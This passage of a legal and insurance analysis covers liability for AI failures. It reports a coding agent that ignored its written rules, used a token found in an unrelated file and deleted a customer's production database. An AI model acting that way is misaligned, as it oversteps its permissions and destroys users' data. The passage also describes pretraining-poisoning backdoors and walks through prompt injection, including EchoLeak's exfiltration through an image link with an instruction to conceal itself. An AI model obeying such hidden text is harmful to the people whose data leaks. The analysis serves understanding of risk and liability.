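Gibberish is a fairly mild failure, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When a request contained an ordinary-looking file path with a company's name in it, their largest model issued a command that would download and run the attacker's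 program. It did so for 92.7% of test requests, counting a request if any of 32 tries succeeded. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the problem, as the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

The largest of these models had 4bn weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. The 92.7% result took about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though some attacks succeeded with roughly the amount in those documents.

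The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning in Hu and colleagues' tests, but when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, larger models lost more of the effect in later training. Neither study settles how size affects a commercial model's vulnerability.

A developer that discovers its model is poisoned may struggle to fix it. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one planted behaviour, but *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) says that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove such behaviour from a deployed model that learned it in fine-tuning. The developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

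### The LiteLLM incident

In one damaging 2026 incident, attackers tampered with a software package rather than training data. The package was LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to many companies' models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. The malicious code exposed passwords and access keys. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number of affected organizations at more than 2,500.

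One of them was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10bn that supplies training data to AI companies. It confirmed a major data breach, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor brought in outside forensic experts, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Meta halted its work with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

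Mercor therefore bore much of the immediate cost of a break-in at another company. It could sue LiteLLM, but open-source licences normally disclaim liability. If Mercor had cyber insurance, that was its best chance of recovering the money. An opponent might point out that customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image escaped, because that image fixes which version of each package it uses. Firms that automatically accepted the newest version could have fixed their versions in a similar way.

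The OECD's monitor labels the event an AI incident because it involved an AI system. An insurer whose policy caps coverage for "AI events" at $500,000 might cite a label like that. The argument would be weak, because nobody altered a model and the same code could have stolen keys from inside any popular library.

The insurer At-Bay (2026) describes another attack, in May 2026, in which a group called TeamPCP compromised 172 software packages used by developers at firms including the French model developer Mistral AI. A week later the group pushed malicious code into more than 5,500 code repositories in under six hours to steal the credentials developers use to build and release software. Someone with those credentials might be able to tamper with a model itself.

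### A criminal's act or the developer's choice?

A developer can fairly say it is a victim too. No one can read all the text a large model trains on, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary tests would have missed the problem. In American law, a third party's crime can break the chain of causation if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) concerned a woman who died after taking Tylenol capsules that a stranger had laced with cyanide. The judge ruled for the maker because the tampering happened after the capsules left the factory and the packaging gave reasonable protection against it.

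Poisoned data from the web enters a model before the developer releases it, so the developer is like a baker whose flour a saboteur contaminated. Even a careful baker is liable to a customer who falls ill, because the loaf is not what the baker meant to make. Poisoning fits this idea of a manufacturing defect better than most model failures do, since no developer intends its model to follow a stranger's hidden command.

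The developer can respond that every copy of the model is the same, as it would if the claim were about a random wrong answer. The claimant would then usually have to argue a design defect and propose an alternative, such as narrower sources, stricter filters or rewriting the training text before use. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false beliefs.

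A developer that trained a model in 2025 would have a hard time calling poisoning unforeseeable, because researchers had argued in 2023 that attackers could feasibly poison public web data. Its better argument is that it could not have detected the poisoned data.

If the poison came from web data, "defect" is the more convincing label in an injured person's claim. The attacker will rarely pay, and of the remaining parties only the developer could choose the sources, filter them and test the result. If someone poisoned the hospital's own records, the developer supplied a sound model and the hospital is the natural defendant. If someone tampered with a package, the answer depends on where. A supplier that publishes a corrupted release has supplied a defective product, like the baker, while one whose release a stranger altered on another download site is a victim of the attack, like the maker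 of Tylenol.

Suppose poisoned web data leads a hospital's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, and the patient's damages are $1m. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the developer and 10% to the hospital.

| How the court treats the attacker's act | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient can recover only from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks the chain of causation | $0 | $0 | $1m |
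| It is a share of the fault, and each defendant pays only its own share | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| It does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes | $1m | $0 | $0 |

The last row is the EU directive's rule on third-party acts. The developer could still seek a contribution from the hospital.

The attacker's involvement may help the developer claim on its own insurance, even if the patient wins. Meta lost its claim for defence costs partly because it could not identify an independent, unforeseen event that caused the harm. A developer whose model was poisoned can point to the planted data as such an event. Its insurer would reply that poisoning was foreseeable, but a developer can know that such attacks happen without expecting this one, just as a shopkeeper knows that burglaries happen.

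### What policies say about poisoning

AXA XL's cyber endorsement covers data poisoning, which AXA XL (2024) describes as contamination of "the training data, not just the client's data", so the cover appears to extend to text that a developer took from the web. *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect* calls poisoning "a type of cyber-attack", which may leave the policyholder to prove that somebody acted deliberately. The endorsement would probably not cover a model that learned a wrong dose from an honest typing error. The product sheet adds that actual cover depends on the policy form.

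A hospital that buys a poisoned model instead of building its own would probably need cover other than Axa XL's cyber endorsement. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* says that the endorsement does not cover risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Cowbell's *Prime One*, a cyber policy for larger organizations, covers AI incidents that involve "unauthorized access, misuse, or manipulation leading to data exposure or system compromise". It doesn't mention poisoning. A poisoned model that leaked records would easily fit that description, but one that merely gave wrong answers would fit only if wrong answers count as a "system compromise".

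Older wording leaves more room for dispute. In a sample cyber policy from Chubb (2019), a "malicious computer act" includes unauthorized access, the malicious "corruption" or "manipulation" of data, and the introduction of harmful code. Poisoning can therefore qualify even if nobody broke in, but the data must be on the policyholder's own system or one that a contractor runs for it. An attacker who edits a public web page has touched neither system, and the developer itself copied the page. The developer could argue that the attacker used the developer's own copying to bring harmful material into its system. That argument is good when the material is a malicious software package but harder to make when it is a paragraph of text.

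The same form pays to restore corrupted data but not to "research and develop" it. If cleaning the dataset cost $200,000 and retraining cost $2m, the insurer would have a reason to classify the retraining as development.

The law firm Reed Smith warns in *Navigating cyber risk* (2025) that insurers may deny that a training dataset counts as "data". It adds that policyholders may find it hard to prove a deliberate attack rather than a malfunction, and that employees often do the poisoning, so exclusions for insiders may apply.

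If poisoning causes a leak, more than one policy may apply. Leung and colleagues note that a poisoned source in a chatbot's database can look like either a cyber intrusion or a technology error. At-Bay warns that a single leak can lead to a privacy claim under one policy and a professional claim under another, with neither policy covering the whole loss.

### Planted in 2024, trained in 2025, lost in 2026

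Poison can stay dormant for years, while insurance policies usually run for one. Suppose the following:

- **20 May 2024:** an outsider publishes the poisoned pages.
- **10 February 2025:** the developer copies the pages and begins training.
- **2 June 2025:** it releases version 1.
- **12 January 2026:** it releases version 1.1, after further training on clean data.
- **9 March 2026:** the secret signal appears in a document at the hospital, and version 1.1 sends patients' records to the outsider.
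- **5 October 2026:** the hospital claims $3m from the developer.

The developer has bought a policy on Chubb's form every January since 2025, with a retroactive date of 1 January 2025. The form covers liability only if the claim is "first made" during the policy period, so only the 2026 policy can apply. The incident must also be one that "first occurs on or after the Retroactive Date".

| Date on which the incident "first occurs" | Result under the 2026 policy |
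|---|---|
| 20 May 2024, when the outsider planted the data | No cover |
| 10 February 2025, when training began | Cover |
| 9 March 2026, when the records leaked | Cover |

The developer has the better argument, because the form's liability section concerns an error or neglect by the policyholder, and the developer had not done anything in May 2024. If it had copied the pages in November 2024, the insurer's position would be much stronger, because the copying would have been the developer's own act. A developer with enough bargaining power can avoid the dispute by negotiating a blank retroactive date, which the form treats as "the beginning of time".

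The form excludes known incidents that happened before the policyholder's first policy in an unbroken series with the same insurer, so changing insurers can be costly. Suppose the developer's security chief noticed the odd pages in November 2025 and could have foreseen a claim. If the developer renewed with Chubb in 2026, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the February 2025 training falls within the series. If it moved to a new insurer with the same wording on 1 January 2026, the exclusion probably applies.

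An earlier incident at another customer can also change which policy covers the hospital's claim. Suppose another customer had suffered the same failure in December 2025, and the developer had reported it under that year's policy. The 2026 policy excludes later incidents that share a "common nexus" with one the insurer has already accepted notice of, so the hospital's claim would normally fall under the 2025 policy and share its limit. If ten customers each lost $3m and the limit was $5m, the insurer would pay them an average of $500,000 each.

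The hospital's claim on its own cyber policy is simpler. Chubb's form covers response costs for an incident "first discovered" during the policy period, and the Oregon State Bar's liability fund (OSB PLF) also uses the date of discovery for some losses in the cover it offers lawyers. If the hospital found the leak in 2026, its 2026 policy applies, regardless of when the poisoning took place.

If the poisoned chatbot had injured a patient in March 2026, the developer would claim under its 2026 general liability policy, because the date of the injury determines which policy applies. That policy might contain one of the new AI exclusions.

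Product liability law adds another date, because American courts generally ask whether the product was defective when it left the maker's control. Version 1.1 hurt the patient, so the date would be 12 January 2026, even though the flaw came from version 1. The later date could matter in a negligence claim. Souly and colleagues published their results in October 2025, between the two releases, so a developer that released version 1.1 without new checks would have less excuse.

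In Europe, the 1985 directive would govern the patient's claim, because both versions reached the market before the new directive applies. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covers software. Under either directive, the right to claim generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, so someone first injured in 2036 by dormant poison in version 1 would be too late.

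## Has a model that is tricked by its input been hacked?

A poisoned model is faulty before the hospital installs it, whereas prompt injection works on a sound model, through text hidden in something it reads while in use, such as an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV. The person who wrote the hidden text may never log in to the hospital's systems, so it is hard to say whether the hospital was hacked or tricked, and insurers often pay very different sums for the two.

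### Why a model obeys text that it should only read

Programmers have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the program send its own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

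Language models don't separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next one. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. A human recruiter would know not to take instructions from an applicant, but nothing in the model's design distinguishes the recruiter's instructions from the text of the CV.

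David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article. He accepts that developers can make the trick harder, for instance by training a model to favour its operator's instructions or by labelling outside text as untrusted. But these methods add a distinction that the technology lacks, so he thinks developers may never remove the weakness entirely. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. He advises limiting the damage by giving a model that is reading a stranger's email no more power than the stranger has. He adds that a language model may be wrong for the job if an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

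OpenAI took much the same view two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to attack its own browser agent, which reads pages and clicks buttons for the user. In one test, the attacking model planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent to resist attacks like those it had found, and expects such work to keep lowering the risk.

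### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read a worker's email and files. In January 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the steps:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email whose instructions read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection misses them.
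2. Days later the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's screen tries to load the image, and that request carries the information to the outsider by way of a Microsoft service that the security settings trusted.

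The employee clicks on nothing and sees at most a broken picture. The email also told Copilot not to mention it.

Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. In June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is a proven attack method, but not a loss that anyone could claim for. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the flaw a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

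The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in a ChatGPT research agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security logs might have no record of the theft. A hospital that lost records this way might have no evidence to give its insurer.

### Does tricking a computer count as hacking?

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their authorized access. It also punishes anyone who intentionally causes damage by sending a program, information, code or command. Many cyber policies use similar language, so both insurers and policyholders will probably cite CFAA cases.

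*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the act to hypothetical cases. In the one closest to prompt injection, a violent man buys a television advertisement in the area where his former partner lives. He hides a sound in the advertisement that no person would recognize as speech but that makes her voice assistant post her location online.

The advertisement arguably transmits a "command" to her device, and the act would almost certainly apply if he had done the same harm by exploiting a software bug. On the other hand, he used voice control, which the device offers to anyone within earshot, and he did not bypass any security. Calo and colleagues cite John Kane, a gambler who found that a certain series of button presses made a video poker machine declare him the winner. The court would not treat this as hacking because Kane had not circumvented anything.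 Calo and colleagues considered the two sides about equally strong.

Calo and colleagues worried about both answers. If trickery counts as hacking, a prosecutor might charge someone who wears makeup to defeat facial recognition, and researchers might stop testing systems for weaknesses. If it doesn't, firms may have too little reason to make models hard to trick, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, judges their security by how well it keeps hackers out. They suggested that the FTC could treat poor resistance to known tricks as unfair in itself. This is a good suggestion because the FTC could then hold a firm to a duty of care without anyone deciding that the person who fooled its product was a hacker.

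In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database after a man offered him about $5,000 to do it. His password was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot access a system, or a part of one, whatever their motive. The Court observed that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal.

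Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that prompt injection does not meet this test. The attacker writes on his own page, and the agent reads a page it is allowed to read and then opens files it is allowed to open, so nobody passes a closed gate. An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that using prompt injection to bypass a restriction written in code is access without authorization.

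Whether tricking a model counts as hacking may depend largely on what the text had to get past. EchoLeak defeated a filter that Microsoft had built to keep such instructions out, and that filter resembles a closed gate. The hidden line in a CV passes through no gate if the software reading it has no filter. The act's section on damage would rarely cover a leak, because the Supreme Court read "damage" as technological harm, such as corrupted files, and a leak only copies files. Hidden text that made an agent delete files would fit that section better.

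### Later rulings on AI systems

The most important ruling since then concerned a shopping agent that nobody had tricked. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that buys things on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under the CFAA and won an injunction in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit overturned on 4 August.

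The judges' central finding was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the shoppers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon through their own computers (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the facts before them, and said they were not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what its assistant did. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they also did not decide whether the access was authorized. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling stayed in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

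If an assistant is a tool, two people could be said to have used it in EchoLeak. The employee asked Copilot the question, but the outsider decided what would leave the company. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the outsider used Copilot to read files he had no right to see. The outsider's lawyer could plausibly reply that his computer never touched those files and that, as in the Amazon case, the person who gained access was the one who set the assistant to work, here the employee.

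OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, nearly provided a test case. In February 2025 it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, under the CFAA and other laws, alleging "dozens" of prompt injection attacks. It also alleged stolen credentials, which are much easier to fit into the act. It dropped the suit in October after another defendant, Doximity, had bought Pathway, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations against Doximity. It settled a third suit within weeks.

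Judges have found it easier to punish injection as dishonesty, which does not require anyone to have broken in. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut court, put white text on the white background of his motions, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd gaps in the printed motions. In August 2026 he held that the trick was inconsistent with Elliott's duty of good faith and took away his right to file electronically. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe this is the first American sanction for an injection aimed at a court. They also expect judges to treat injection as an "improper means" of taking trade secrets, because it works by deception.

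### "Unauthorized access" in an insurance policy

Suppose the hospital's staff use an assistant like Copilot, and an outsider's email makes it leak information. If the leak includes patients' records, the hospital can rely on its data breach cover, as it could with the chatbot. A claim is harder if the leak contains no personal data, only something like the hospital's confidential bid for a local clinic. Data breach cover may not apply, so the hospital would have to show "unauthorized access" or a "security failure" to recover the cost of its investigators.

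The insurer would first cite Van Buren, where the Supreme Court took "access" in computing to mean entering a system or part of one. The outsider did not enter any system, and the assistant had permission to read both his email and the bid. The insurer could add that if this weakness is inherent in language models, as the NCSC believes, the hospital's security did not fail, because the model worked as language models normally do.

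The hospital's lawyers have good answers. The Supreme Court was interpreting a criminal statute and worried about making criminals of ordinary office workers. That worry doesn't apply to an insurance contract, where any real doubt about the wording should favour the policyholder. Van Buren also had a valid password, whereas the outsider had no right to see anything. EchoLeak got past several defences that Microsoft had built to stop such attacks, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical. If this attack was similar, "security failure" is a natural description. "Unauthorized access" is less certain, because the hospital has to persuade a judge that a person can access a file by getting someone else's software to fetch it.

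Both sides could also cite Coalition's policy for the Barton council, which names prompt injection. The hospital would argue that this wording reflects how the industry understands "security failure", and its insurer would argue that Coalition had to name prompt injection because the ordinary term does not include it.

A broker has reason to ask the insurer, before anything leaks, to include manipulation of an AI system through its input in the policy's definition of a security failure. The broker should also check that the policy treats vendor-run systems as the hospital's own, since an assistant like Copilot runs partly on the vendor's servers. The risk in asking is that the insurer agrees but sets a small limit on this coverage, as many insurers did with social engineering fraud.

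### A payment sent by a deceived agent

Suppose the hidden text tells the hospital's purchasing agent that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent pays the outsider $400,000. Before insurance is considered, payment law determines whether the hospital's bank must return the money.

For American businesses the answer is usually no. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a customer generally bears the loss if it agreed on a reasonable security procedure with its bank and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. This holds even if nobody at the business authorized the payment. The agent used the hospital's genuine credentials, so the bank followed the agreed procedure. A customer can avoid the loss by proving that the fraudster got in through neither its staff nor anything it controlled, but the agent belonged to the hospital.

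American consumers have more protection. Federal law limits their losses when someone else starts a transfer without their authority, but it offers them little when a fraudster talks them into sending the money.

| How the money left | Who started the transfer | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password | The thief | At most $50 |
| A fraudster persuaded the customer to send it | The customer | $2,000 |
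| Hidden text made the customer's AI agent send it | In dispute | At most $50, or $2,000 |

In the bottom row, the bank would compare the agent to a relative who borrows the customer's card. A customer who lends a card normally bears whatever the relative spends, even beyond what they agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop. The customer can reply that the lending rule covers only people, and that the Ninth Circuit, though reading a different statute, has held that an agent is a tool. On that view, the fraudster started the transfer, because the fraudster controlled the tool at that moment. The bank would answer that the customer switched the agent on and gave it the account. The bank's argument is simpler, but under it a customer who never saw the fraudulent message would be worse off than one who lost a password.

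Less depends on the label in Britain. Since October 2024, banks there have had to repay up to £85,000 to most individuals whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. It is not clear how those rules apply when the fraudster has tricked only a piece of software.

With no help from its bank, the hospital would claim on its crime policy. Suppose that policy has a $25,000 retention and covers computer fraud up to $1m and social engineering fraud, where a fraudster tricks staff into paying, up to $100,000. The hospital would collect $375,000 if the loss counts as computer fraud, but only $100,000 if it counts as social engineering fraud.

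The insurer would argue that the hospital authorized its agent to pay suppliers and that the agent paid because of a false message, much as Apache's staff did. The hospital has a better case than Apache, because no employee approved the payment and the text acted on a machine, as the code in Medidata's emails did. But if the hospital loses that argument, the coverage with the smaller limit may not apply either, because it often requires that the fraudster deceived an employee.

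Having a person approve an agent's actions can change the insurance claim. OpenAI advises users to review an agent's requests for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email, and a careful hospital would do the same for payments. But if a clerk approves the $400,000 without spotting the fraud, the insurer can argue that the outsider fooled an employee, and offer $100,000. The hospital could then recover $275,000 less than if no one had reviewed the payment, even though such reviews prevent most frauds.

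### Vulnerability, social engineering or expected behaviour

When a researcher reports a prompt injection, the vendor decides how to classify it. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability. In 2025, the security firm FireTail showed that invisible characters could steer Google's Gemini assistant, but Google classed this as social engineering and declined to fix it as a security bug. A vendor can also close a report as expected behaviour, arguing that the customer asked the assistant to read the inbox and act on it, and the assistant did so.

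| Vendor's label | Who has to act | Effect on the customer's insurance claim | Effect on a claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The vendor, plus the customer if there is an update to install | Supports "security failure" | The vendor has acknowledged a flaw |
| Social engineering | The user, by being more careful | Points towards the lower limit for tricked staff | The vendor can blame the user |
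| Expected behaviour | The customer, by restricting what the assistant can reach | Lets the insurer argue that nothing failed | The vendor denies a flaw but concedes that it designed the product to act this way |

These labels don't bind judges or insurers, but each is evidence that the vendor created before the dispute began. Listing a flaw as a vulnerability can also hurt customers who update their own software. They learn from the listing that they need to act, and some cyber policies reduce cover if a customer leaves a known flaw open too long. EchoLeak didn't create this problem because Microsoft fixed the flaw itself.

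OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, and advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites where possible and to give it narrow instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognize scams but only OpenAI can repair its model. The objection is partly fair, but OpenAI also retrained its agent and fixed ShadowLeak, so it has not used the comparison as a reason to leave flaws unfixed.

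The CFAA puts no pressure on vendors because, as Calo and colleagues point out, it creates no liability for designing vulnerable software. Khanna looks instead to the FTC, which in 2003 settled with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers against SQL injection. He proposes that firms deploying AI agents should owe a similar duty of reasonable care. But Guess could have fixed its problem completely, and nobody can yet do that for prompt injection. The duty would therefore have to cover how much an agent is allowed to do after reading text from a stranger.

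By that test, the hospital is mostly responsible for the $400,000 payment, because it chose to let one agent both read outside email and pay new accounts when it could have required a call to a number already on file. For the leak through a Copilot-like assistant, the vendor should fix the flaw and bear more of the loss, whichever of the three labels it put on the report, because the hospital bought a finished product and could not inspect or change the filter that missed the email.

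## Who pays when a model causes harm and nobody attacked it?

An AI agent can cause a loss even though nobody has deceived it, hacked its owner or poisoned its model. The victim has no criminal to blame, and a cyber policy may not cover the event. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

### PocketOS

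On 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live copy its customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a delete command to Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could delete data.

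Railway confirms the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system ran it as it would any customer's command. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there.

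At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. His customers opened on Saturday morning with no record of who was coming to collect a car, and he spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and by 27 April it had recovered the data (Crane's post, quoted in Tom's Hardware, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's account leaves out the recovery, which makes the loss look permanent.

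PocketOS and the rental firms seem to have borne most of the loss, in disruption and staff time. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but neither he nor Railway mentioned insurance or compensation in their posts. Hosting contracts often cap the host's liability at about a year's fees. If PocketOS's costs were $40,000 and its contract capped Railway's liability at $6,000, PocketOS would have to find the other $34,000 elsewhere. The malfunction doctrine would be little help, because the loss was purely financial.

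Crane blames both vendors. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but its agent ignored written rules against them. Railway let a single request delete a production volume without confirmation. Either company could answer that PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and kept no recent backup elsewhere. Crane's best point is that a model can ignore written rules, so the token's permissions and the interface have to enforce the limits. Railway controlled the interface, and its repairs suggest it agreed that the interface should enforce limits.

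### Why a cyber policy may not respond

Cyber insurance policies are written on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, but in the PocketOS case a company's own agent used valid credentials. Infosecurity Magazine calls this mismatch "the PocketOS problem". *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises insurance buyers to check whether their policy requires an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorized credentials.

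PocketOS could reasonably argue that the agent's access was unauthorized, because nobody gave it the token and it used a credential meant for one job to do another. The insurer could cite Van Buren, where a valid password mattered more than its user's purpose. PocketOS would have a much stronger case under a definition that covers unauthorized *use* of a system as well as access to it.

PocketOS might instead claim for a "systems failure", but the Barton council's wording excludes design failures in other companies' software. Crane has publicly called Railway's failures "architectural", which helps a claim against Railway, but an insurer using the Barton wording could quote that description as a reason not to pay.

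| Policy | PocketOS's own costs | Claims by the rental firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, security failures only | Covered if using the token was unauthorized | The same |
| Cyber, with systems failure cover | Possibly covered, unless the insurer blames Railway's design | Usually not covered |
| Tech E&O | Not covered | Probably covered, if PocketOS is liable under its contracts |
| Performance guarantee on the agent | Covered only if the agent missed a measured target | Not covered |
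| General liability | Not covered | Probably not, because standard forms exclude loss of electronic data |

A performance guarantee is a poor fit for this kind of loss because it measures averages. Suppose a vendor promised that its agent would complete 99% of tasks without making an unapproved change. An agent that completed 9,999 tasks properly and destroyed the database on the next would score 99.99%, and the guarantee would pay nothing. The professional cover in the third row is more useful, but it pays only when a customer makes a claim. If a company repairs the damage itself and no customer makes a claim, it may have no policy that covers the cost.

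### What insurers told Reuters

Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber wording, according to an August 2026 Reuters article carried by Carrier Management, for which Reuters spoke to eight executives and some analysts. The insurers were mostly clarifying how the wording applied to AI, not adding exclusions. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, said cyber policies would cover some losses caused by agents. He thought cases with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorized use of credentials were harder.

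Reuters also reported that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a "non-cyber event". That view is reasonable. Suppose a hospital authorizes an agent to order supplies, and the agent buys ten times as many gloves as the hospital needs because its forecast was wrong. No system failed and no data leaked. A cyber insurer that paid for the gloves would be insuring the hospital's purchasing decisions, a risk its premiums didn't account for.

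Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, told Reuters that QBE treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". If an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, QBE's cyber policy still covers the loss. This contradicts the other view less than it seems to, because an insurer could cover losses from an agent that leaks records and refuse to pay for the gloves. The views do conflict over cases like PocketOS, where the damage looks like a hacker's work but came from the company's own software. QBE's position also seems hard to reconcile with its reported low limit for hijacked language models, since it is unclear why a familiar risk would need a smaller limit.

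"Acting as designed" would be hard to apply to PocketOS, since Cursor's own rules told the agent not to do what it did. In other disputes, a deployer's customer could use the phrase about an agent to argue that the deployer is liable, and the deployer's insurer could then repeat it as a reason to refuse the claim. The Raine family's lawyers use almost the same words about ChatGPT to argue that OpenAI is liable.

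Insurers also worry about one model failing in many places at once. An Aon executive, quoted in the Financial Times and cited by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400m loss but not 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. At $500,000 each, those claims would total $5bn. Some insurers already exclude such failures, so a deployer may have the least cover when its vendor's error affects many customers at once.

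### "The machine did it"

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. When Moffatt complained, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

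The tribunal said Air Canada's argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and that Moffatt had no reason to think one page more reliable than another. He won C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

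The Air Canada decision binds no other court, but it applies ordinary law and other judges would probably agree with it. The damages were also smaller than almost any insurance retention, so a company in Air Canada's position would pay them itself. If 10,000 passengers had relied on the same answer, the damages would have been about C$6.5m, and the airline and its insurer would have to argue about whether that was one error or 10,000.

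California has put a similar rule into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another party.

If a PocketOS customer sued in California, AB 316 would prevent PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from defending themselves by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Each could still argue that one of the others, or Railway, was at fault, so the law doesn't settle who pays. It also covers only defendants accused of causing harm through AI, not insurers refusing claims. The deployer's insurer could still argue that no security failure occurred because the agent acted alone, even though the deployer can't use that fact to defend itself against its customer.

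### The UK test

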